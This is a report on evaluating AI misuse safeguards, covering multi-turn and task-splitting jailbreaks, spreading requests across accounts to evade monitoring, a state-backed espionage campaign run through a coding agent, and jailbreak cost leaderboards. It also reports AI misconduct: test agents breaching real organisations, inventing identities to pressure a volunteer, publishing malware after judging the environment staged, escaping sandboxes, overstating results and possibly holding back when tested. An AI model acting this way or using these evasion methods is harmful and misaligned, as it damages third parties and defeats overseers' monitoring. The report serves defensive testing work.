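Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes STING, a system from researchers at the Swiss university EPFL. In STING, an automated attacker plans a harmful task in stages and adapts its requests to the agent's replies over a series of exchanges. The researchers ran it on 176 harmful scenarios against agents built on several leading models. It consistently succeeded more often than single-prompt tests, and for some models agents completed about twice as many harmful tasks. The rates were similar across the seven languages tested, although earlier work had found that translating a request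 into a less common language could get past safeguards.

Splitting a task between models creates a harder problem. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that does not. In one experiment, they used Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together to produce code with deliberate security flaws. The pair succeeded about 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than 3% of the time alone. The problem does not depend on the age of these models. The strong model answered only harmless questions, so a test of its refusals would have found nothing wrong.

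Monitoring across requests can detect much of the misuse that attackers hide by splitting a task into parts, as long as one monitor sees enough of those parts. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, built a set of split tasks covering questions, image generation and agents. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. A small, cheap model that reviewed the accumulated requests at each step achieved a 93% defence rate, and it remained effective when the researchers mixed in unrelated tasks.

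Attackers are harder to detect when they split their requests among several accounts. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary user to send each of 20 requests. A single request raises the odds that an account belongs to an attacker to only 2 in 100,000, so blocking it would mostly hurt innocent people. If the requests are independent evidence, all 20 together multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, making the account about ten times as likely to belong to an attacker as to an ordinary user. If the attacker divides the requests equally among four accounts, the odds for each account rise only 32-fold, to about 1 in 3,000.

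In practice, evidence of misuse accumulates more slowly, because an honest security researcher may send many of the same requests. But a human analyst can use information that a classifier lacks. AI Snake Oil notes that an analyst may have hundreds of queries from an account to judge, and sometimes an actual attack as evidence of intent. Identity checks that link the four accounts would allow their evidence to be combined again. However, no monitor at the first company can see the requests that the attacker sends to a rival company or to an open model run at home.

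### How a real attacker's set-up differed from a single-prompt test

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's report, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to common security tools. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

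A single-prompt test sends the model one openly harmful request, usually through a text interface, and checks whether it refuses. Such a test would have missed most of what made this campaign possible. The group gave Claude small technical tasks without the context that would have revealed their purpose, and claimed to be a legitimate security firm doing defensive work. The harm came from actions across many steps, so a refusal of a single request to break into the same organisations would have been almost no evidence that Claude would resist this campaign.

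Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity in mid-September 2025, but only after some break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. The group was easier to spot because it sent thousands of requests, often several per second. A more patient attacker would have been harder to detect. The model also hindered the group by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing login details, so getting past the safeguards did not guarantee a successful attack. Most of these details come from Anthropic alone, and outsiders cannot check its estimate of how much of the work the AI did.

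Ordinary criminals use similar methods. In *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's security research arm, found from logs of attackers' prompts that the attackers got past safeguards by splitting tasks across sessions and claiming ownership. Developers should therefore include this behaviour in tests for modestly skilled attackers as well as for state-backed teams.

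### What single prompts and refusal rates miss

A year after disclosing the campaign, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to improve tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. An evaluator should ask whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. A refusal is only indirect evidence of safety under this definition.

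Anthropic objects to refusal rates because a model can score well by refusing too much. Ryan recounts in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model that declines every question about suicide would do well on such a test while failing people in crisis. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

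Some tests disguise prompts by encoding them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a 99% refusal rate on harmless encoded prompts would be a catastrophic result for a model that refuses only 10% of them in plain text, but unremarkable for one that refuses 95%. A test that sends only harmful prompts cannot distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that rejects anything in an unusual format. Of the ten testing defects the paper lists, six made models look safer than they were. Such errors easily go unnoticed because few people look for a fault in a test when its results show no successful attacks.

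Anthropic's other main concern is that a model may respond well to a first message and badly to a later one. According to Business Standard, Anthropic proposes testing for this with a second AI model that plays the user and adapts to each reply. In one example, the user gradually presents a romance scam as an effort to find a partner for a widowed relative. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point in the conversation.

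Conversation length matters with this way of grading, because each extra reply gives the model another chance to fail. Developers who report these results therefore need to state how many turns they allowed.

Even sending the same prompt repeatedly can reveal failures that a single attempt misses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 harmful goals and 100 attempts at each. For every goal, at least one answer contained no recognised refusal phrase, so a crude automated check would give the attacker a 100% success rate. People who inspected the answers put the rate at about 42%.

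Public rankings of models cover only some of the routes an attacker could take. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers only single prompts and excludes agents, and the leaderboard from the research organisation FAR.AI tested only one route. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) balances refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones, and includes a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. These rankings can help people compare models under the same conditions, but Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings tested.

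### Deciding what to test first

A developer can track the gaps in a table with routes as rows and safeguards as columns. The entries below are for an invented developer. "Tested" means that testers have tried to defeat the safeguard on that route.

| Route | Refusal training | Classifiers | Monitoring across requests | Identity checks and bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
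| API, text | Tested | Tested | **Untested** | Tested |
| API, files, images and tool results | **Untested** | **Untested** | **Untested** | Same as API, text |
| Coding agent | **Untested** | **Untested** | **Untested** | Same as chat app |
| Fine-tuning service | **Untested** | Tested | **Untested** | Same as API, text |
| Cloud reseller | Same as API, text | **Untested** | **Untested** (reseller holds logs) | **Untested** (reseller's checks) |
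| Version for vetted users | Relaxed | Relaxed | **Untested** | Tested |
| Stolen or shared account | Same as the account's usual route | Same as the account's usual route | **Untested** | Checks defeated; bans **untested** |
| Leaked weights | Removable | None | None | None |

If a route's safeguard is listed as "same as" another's, the developer should confirm that both routes use the same version and settings, and send a few requests through each to check. A route listed as "none" has no safeguard to test, so the developer has to rely on its protection against theft.

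An attacker can choose the easiest route, so thorough testing of the chat app is little use if another route is much easier. The developer first sets aside routes that the attackers in the threat model cannot reach. For example, a novice with $30,000 is unlikely to steal a model's weights but might buy a stolen account. Experts then estimate the lowest and highest plausible evasion cost for each remaining route. A reasonable rule is to start with the untested route that could plausibly have the lowest evasion cost.

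Suppose tests show that an attacker needs 30 days to evade the chat app's safeguards, and experts estimate 3 to 40 days for the coding agent, 5 to 60 for images and 25 to 35 for the reseller. The developer should test the coding agent first, because an attacker might need only three days there. It should start with the coding agent safeguard whose failure would shorten the attacker's work most. If the agent turns out to take 20 days, the developer should test images next, since they could still be quicker. If images take 45 days, the developer can leave the reseller until later, because even the lowest estimate for it is above 20 days.

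This rule works only if the ranges are wide enough to reflect how little the experts know. Anthropic found the weakness in Opus 4.6 by testing a setting where its usual training turned out to work less well. A confident estimate based on text results could have put that setting far down the list. A developer should therefore reserve some tests for routes chosen at random, and widen its other estimates if the results are surprising. It should also let some testers use all the routes together, because an attacker can plan in the chat app, write code with the agent and send the most suspicious requests to an open model.

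## Building test environments that match real conditions

After choosing a route to test, a developer needs an environment that simulates the conditions of a real attack by that route. It has to include the model and its safeguards, the attacker's tools, time and money, and the network or laboratory where the attacker would work. No environment matches reality completely, but a result is still useful if the developer knows whether each difference makes the risk look larger or smaller.

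### Six conditions to match

| Condition | Common mismatch | Effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Testing an earlier version than the one released | Usually too low |
| Safeguards | Testing with stricter settings than customers get | Too low |
| Tools | Testing the model alone when attackers can add software | Too low |
| Length of interaction | Stopping the test early | Too low |
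| Attacker's budget | Allowing fewer attempts than the attacker could afford | Too low |
| Target's defences | Attacking a network that nobody defends | Too high |

Five of these mismatches make a model look safer than it is. The sixth, an undefended target, makes it look more dangerous, but nobody knows by how much, so a developer cannot rely on it to offset a short test.

Versions of a model can differ in what they can do, even under the same name. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong offensive cyber abilities. The first could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but the second did so in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Further training can also strengthen or weaken refusals, so developers should repeat safeguard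 tests on the version they release.

Safeguards in a test need the same settings that customers get on the access route being tested. Some tests use a mix of safeguards that nobody has in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that ran without classifiers or monitoring, on models that still had their safety training. Such a test can understate what the model would do without any safeguards, because the model still refuses some requests. It can also overstate what a customer could get, because the classifiers are missing.

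Tools can make a nearly impossible task easy. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, RAND, 2026) returned to hacking challenges from an earlier study, in which people with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 almost never solved the harder ones. In 2026 the coding agent Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. The model had also improved, so the agent's tools account for only part of the change. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked models by what each could do without supporting software, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that adding one piece of such software overturned the ranking.

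For agents, the length of an interaction depends on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model may read and write. AISI caps its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt when the cap was removed.

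An attacker can also spend their budget on repeated attempts. Sperisen and colleagues spent less than $20 in total on all their challenges, so the novice in the earlier threat model, who has $30,000, could repeat the whole set 1,500 times. Testers can plot success against spending and use the result at the budget their threat model assumes.

Defences are the hardest condition to copy because a test has to reproduce how well they work in practice. In one exercise, AI agents looked for weaknesses in a copy of AISI's systems with the same defences. AISI found that one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A tester who had assumed that the system worked would have underestimated the risk.

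### Separating the safeguards from the model's inability

Even in a well-matched environment, an attack can fail either because the safeguards stopped it or because the model was not capable enough. A paired design distinguishes these causes by running the same tasks on the unsafeguarded model and on the deployed system.

Suppose the deployed system completes 6 of 100 harmful tasks. If the same model completes 60 without safeguards, the safeguards have stopped 54 of them, or 90%. If it completes only 8 without safeguards, they have stopped a quarter, and the low score mostly reflects the model's inability. Testing only the deployed system gives 6% in both cases. If the developer in the second case then releases a better model that can do 60 of the tasks, and the safeguards still stop only a quarter, the deployed system will complete 45.

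The difference in performance between the unsafeguarded model and the deployed system measures the effect of the safeguards only if both have the same tools, token limits and number of attempts. Each run also needs a fresh copy of the environment. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target. If the unsafeguarded model goes first and the deployed system builds on its progress, the safeguards will look weaker than they are. Human testers also carry over what they have learned, so each system needs its own group of testers.

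Training a model to answer everything may also change how capable it is. Developers can check this by testing both that model and the safeguarded one on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the scores differ, either the extra training has changed the model's ability or the safeguards are blocking legitimate work. Developers should be able to tell which from the logs.

Testers using the deployed version must try to get past the safeguards, as an attacker would. If they send only plain requests, the comparison measures how the safeguards perform against someone who gives up at the first refusal. A developer can also test a version with refusal training but no classifiers, to see how much protection each provides.

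The developer can always run a paired test, which compares the model with and without its safeguards. An outside researcher with an ordinary account can test only the deployed system, and so cannot tell whether a safeguard worked or the model was unable to answer. To run the paired test, an outside researcher needs the unsafeguarded model, access to the deployed system with a customer's settings, and proof that both use the same version of the underlying model. Logs showing which safeguard acted help explain any difference between the two results.

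Few outsiders get this much access. AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can have developers' classifiers switched off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The model's refusal training remains unless the developer supplies a version without it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within the company. Anthropic's would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That should be enough for a paired test. However, Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, which is already its business partner. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

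### From question sets to realistic trials

The environment that requires the fewest resources is a set of questions, with a second model grading the answers against experts' marking guides. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimates that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. They can cover many topics, but they do not resemble real use, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. When the threat model concerns novices, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. An expert's question can draw out an answer that a novice would not know how to request.

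The next step up is a task that the model carries out with tools. In cybersecurity this is often a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. Scoring is easy because the agent either finds the text or does not. But most challenges test one skill at a time. Irregular, an evaluation company, notes in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on separate tasks but then fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that isolated tasks underestimate risk, but these failures suggest that they overestimate it, because a model that can do each step but cannot connect them is less dangerous than its scores imply.

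Simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, test whether an agent can connect the steps. Trials with human participants show what people manage to do with a model's help. These trials take the most time, so AISI reserves them for cases where quicker tests have found something worrying. This saves effort, but if a quicker test misses a problem, the longer trial never happens. AISI considers it an open question how far results from quicker tests can replace those from more intensive ones.

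### The AI Security Institute's 32-step network

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database by finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

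In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack by any model. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI's May update reported 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

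With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 successes to 6 could be luck. Two versions that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's success on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before. All these results predate OpenAI's release of Astra, and scores were still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so the results may understate what current models can do.

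Attacking the range is easier than attacking a real network in several ways. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover getting in. The network is small and has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI still listed these gaps in July. From the April results, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access, but that the tests could not show whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

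In a hypothetical case where each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and remove the attacker, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would finish. A success rate of 6 in 10 would fall to roughly 1 in 9. An agent that was harder to detect would succeed more often, so testers need working defences in the simulation to measure how well an agent avoids detection.

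Some tests have started to include defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated networks, reports that AI systems could alter malicious code to get past the defences on individual machines. Booz Allen used a defended network and scored models from traffic records and security logs. Such records matter because models can exaggerate what they have achieved, as Claude did during the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and a live response to attacks.

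The hypothetical attack on a regional utility had two bottlenecks that were assumed to stop most novices: moving through an unfamiliar network and disrupting industrial equipment. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and a model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A novice who got the same help might pass both bottlenecks if nobody was defending the utility. The result does not show how often safeguards would block that help, because AISI normally tested with the developers' cyber classifiers off.

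### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, much depends on whether a model's advice helps novices with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

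Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they had no guidance, so they had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

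Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). These results show no sign that the models helped people finish, but with only nine successes, the trial could have missed even a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

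They therefore combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as someone without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large benefit, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. The estimated improvement for the whole core sequence was 1.3 times, again with a wide interval, whereas multiplying 1.4 across three tasks would give nearly 3.

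Partial progress gives firmer evidence of a benefit. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Among participants with a model, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without one, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Models helped less with assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

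The trial had no group using the deployed safeguards. The models' classifiers were turned off, so the trial measured how much unprotected models help people beyond what the internet already offers. Adding a third group with the normal safeguards would make it a paired test, but the trial would have to be very large. If 10% of people succeeded without safeguards and 5% with them, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paired tests are much easier to run with agents, which can repeat a task hundreds of times.

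The trial's biggest limitation today is the age of its models. Most of the work used models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. In the RAND work, people with chatbots from the same summer showed no significant uplift at hacking, yet agents solved the same challenges the following spring. Biology may change more slowly because an agent cannot do the manual work. But a better model could avoid mistakes such as wrong sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer of them. They also warn that more skilled users could get more from the models, and that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

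The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Succeeding in the trial therefore takes much less ability than carrying out an attack. The result is evidence about mid-2025 models, but to argue that a current model adds little, a developer needs a new trial or a strong reason to think that the current model helps no more than those models did.

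### When a test reaches real organisations

A realistic cyber test gives a capable agent a target and the means to attack it. In 2026, agents in several such tests attacked real organisations.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the test environment, which Irregular had supplied, the prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, which the model attacked instead. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

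Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* reports that OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents in early August. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario. The Hugging Face breach had a different cause, a previously unknown software flaw that let OpenAI's models escape from an isolated environment.

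AISI deliberately left the internet connection open. In 10 of 122 runs in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and strengthened its controls, and by October 1 it could resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and AISI monitors each test as it runs. Staff also check that agents can solve the task by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going outside the task.

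Anthropic similarly recommends checking every path to the internet before a test starts and telling the model which systems it may attack. Clear instructions help, but AISI thinks containment should not depend on the model following them. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes an open letter with 499 signatures in which scientists called on organisations to keep models with offensive cyber abilities off the internet by default. They also want international standards for containment and public records of failures. SC Media's commentary adds that evaluators should record the configuration of every run so that customers can later find out whether a fault affected their results.

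Disconnecting a test from the internet makes it somewhat less realistic, because real attackers are online. The difference may be small if agents mainly need the connection to download tools, as they did at AISI, since testers can provide local copies. A sealed environment can also make results more accurate. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of its test environment and copied answers from the internet. A tester who missed this would have overestimated the model's ability.

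Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. It could test this claim by running the same scenarios in a sealed environment with those safeguards on.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with a real user, and it is hard to hide every clue that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating the agent and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite precautions.

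A model that recognizes a test can bias the result in either direction. If it refuses more often when it suspects a test, the safeguards look stronger than they are, and if it holds back its abilities, the unsafeguarded model looks weaker than it is. But a model may also do things in a supposed simulation that it would refuse to do in reality. In Anthropic's second incident, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the malicious package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and went ahead.

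Evaluators can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its incidents. AISI searched its July runs using automated scanning and expert reading. This method catches only the suspicions that a model writes down. A more direct check is to run the same task with and without obvious clues that it is a test, such as invented company names or a prompt that mentions an evaluation. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests with the clues and 80% without them, the 95% figure overstates the protection. Developers can also compare test behaviour with records of real use, where their privacy rules allow. If they have access to the model's internal workings, they can try to suppress the patterns associated with recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

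These checks mostly concern refusals and the model's own abilities. If a separate classifier always gives the same text the same score, that score does not depend on whether the model suspects a test. In a paired test, evaluators should check both models, because the unsafeguarded model could hold back even if the deployed one does not.

Misuse tests that remove every sign of being a test leave out part of the threat, because attackers can fake those signs. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did this by posing as a security firm. Developers therefore need results both for when the model treats the situation as real and for when it treats it as an exercise. If the safeguards are weaker in the second case, an attacker can exploit that by describing the attack as a test.

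## Red-teaming the safeguards and measuring the effort to get past them

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a red team learns little from finding one unless it also records how much work the search took. A novice is far more likely to find a bypass that an expert can discover in ten minutes than one that takes the expert a month. The main result of red-teaming is therefore a measure of the effort needed to get past the safeguards.

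Skilled people can red-team the safeguards, and so can programs that run thousands of prepared attacks or adapt their attacks to the model's replies. If any attack succeeds, the safeguards have a weakness. How much a failed attack proves depends on who tried it, how they went about it and how they graded the model's answers.

### Who should be on the red team

A red team's failure is reassuring only if real attackers would have failed too. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are on average more competent than the novices in their threat model. Their hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and also runs a public competition. The competition brings in a wider range of testers, since a few contractors with similar backgrounds may all overlook the same weakness.

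Contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply, while competitors are paid only for the requests they fulfil. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, because bored testers stop looking for new attacks. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer or benefit from the model's release, since that would reward them for failing to get past the safeguards.

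Testers need at least the resources of the attacker they represent, such as the internet, other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. They also need the same information, so if the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at release, it should give testers that description beforehand. Testers may take requests in any order and begin with the easiest, while a real attacker has to follow a plan. This makes the safeguards look somewhat weaker than they are.

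The grading rules also affect how hard the task is. In the most realistic version, testers don't know the right answer and face a heavy penalty for submitting a wrong one, much as a real attacker would lose time by following bad instructions. Clymer and colleagues choose an easier version with no penalty, in which testers can submit as often as a rate limit allows. In the easiest version, testers know the answer from the start and only have to get the model to produce it. This is less realistic but suits long-running tests, in which testers eventually get requests they have already solved.

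All of this is designed around novices. A developer worried about professional criminals or state-backed teams would need a much stronger red team, and the first team's results would not apply to those attackers.

### The evasion-cost curve

Clymer and colleagues record each tester's progress as an evasion-cost curve, which plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The table shows four points on a hypothetical tester's curve, assuming that each ban would delay an attacker by two days.

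| Requests fulfilled | Days of testing | Bans so far | Days including bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 26 |
| 20 | 9 | 10 | 29 |

The first ten requests took this tester 26 days and the next ten only three, probably because the tester had found a bypass that worked on most requests. An average of about a day and a half per request would not show this difference. An attacker who had the same bypass could skip most of the 26 days.

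The developer then combines the curves from all the testers. Clymer and colleagues keep the whole distribution instead of a single average, which matters when a few people are much faster than the rest. Suppose nine testers need 30 days to fulfil ten requests and one needs two days. The average is about 27 days, but if attackers vary in the same way, one in ten would need only two days.

Testers also stop, whereas attackers may continue for months, so the developer has to extrapolate the curve beyond the data. This is risky because a curve that has been flat for six weeks can steepen the day someone finds a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues think it is generally better to keep the red team working after release than to test occasionally and rely on extrapolation.

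### Why bans need their own test

The developer adds a time penalty to testers' totals instead of banning them, because with real bans they would spend much of their time replacing accounts, and the results would depend heavily on when each ban happened. Telling testers about each penalty gives them a reason to avoid detection, as a real attacker would.

To find out how much time to add, the developer has a separate red team try to get around the identity checks. Some methods are illegal, so experts have to estimate how long those would take. The developer needs to run this test only once for a given set of identity checks, and existing studies may already provide an estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer tests components separately and combines the results.

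Adding a fixed delay for every ban can overstate the protection. An attacker who prepares ten accounts in advance does not have to wait two days after each ban, so the second red team should measure how long it takes to get a batch of accounts as well as a single one.

The test also has to account for fixes to the safeguards. In the example, the developer updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered bypasses. Experts judge that a novice could use at most three answers a day, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests.

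### How many hours experts need

The UK AI Security Institute publishes a simpler measure, the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This roughly marks the point where the curve of evasion effort turns steep. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart, which matches the 40-fold difference in the institute's own report. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours.

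Seven hours is a large improvement but still less than one working day, and the novices in Clymer and colleagues' threat model spend more than two weeks on an attempt. A novice would probably take much longer than AISI's experts to find a bypass, though buying or copying one could be quick.

The figures also vary widely by subject. According to Davies, getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a developer cannot use the biological figure to argue that its model is safe from cyber misuse. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

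A single number of hours does not show how much the experts differed or how many answers they could get before finding the universal jailbreak. The experts also gain experience from one model to the next, so they might get past the same safeguards faster the second time. If so, the rise to seven hours understates how much the safeguards improved.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Expert time is scarce, and different teams' hours are hard to compare. The nonprofit FAR.AI instead ran the same prepared attacks against several companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports the results for four flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

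FAR.AI assembled 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. It calls each combination of techniques a variant, and more than 100 million variants are possible. A program drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technically specific requests that two outside experts had each reviewed. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

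Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested them in stages. It first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. It tested those on 24 new requests, again keeping the ones that worked on at least half, and ran the remaining variants on the full set of 72. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

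| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The red-teamer's choices worked 77% of the time against Grok, compared with 6.3% for random choices, and 46% of the time against Gemini, compared with 1.8%. FAR.AI also tested two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in either.

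The results also differed by domain. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four flagship models, probably in part because all four companies screen biological requests heavily. When FAR.AI sent the harmful biological requests undisguised, the companies' systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model could answer. For cyber requests, Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems blocked most or all, while Google's and SpaceXAI's blocked none at that stage. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested, which conflicts with the finding for biology.

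### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 comes from a different formula, which assumes an attacker who tries each variant on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on 103 and stops at the first that passes. The formula also adjusts the result when many successful variants are near-copies of each other.

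By this second formula, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the four domains where the search succeeded. The gap between the weak and strong models is then still large, at least 24-fold to 139-fold depending on the model and domain, but smaller than the gap of about 245-fold from comparing $58 directly with $14,200.

The estimated cost depends on the formula, even for one model in one domain. For Grok in cyber, the launch post gives a cost of $24, the second formula gives $206, and a version in which the attacker skips the quick first check gives $954. Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula and found that the ranking of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the dollar figures.

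The $14,200 figure is also a lower bound that depends on how many variants FAR.AI tested. It is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. The matching figures show that the same search failed against all of these safeguards, but not that the safeguards are equally strong.

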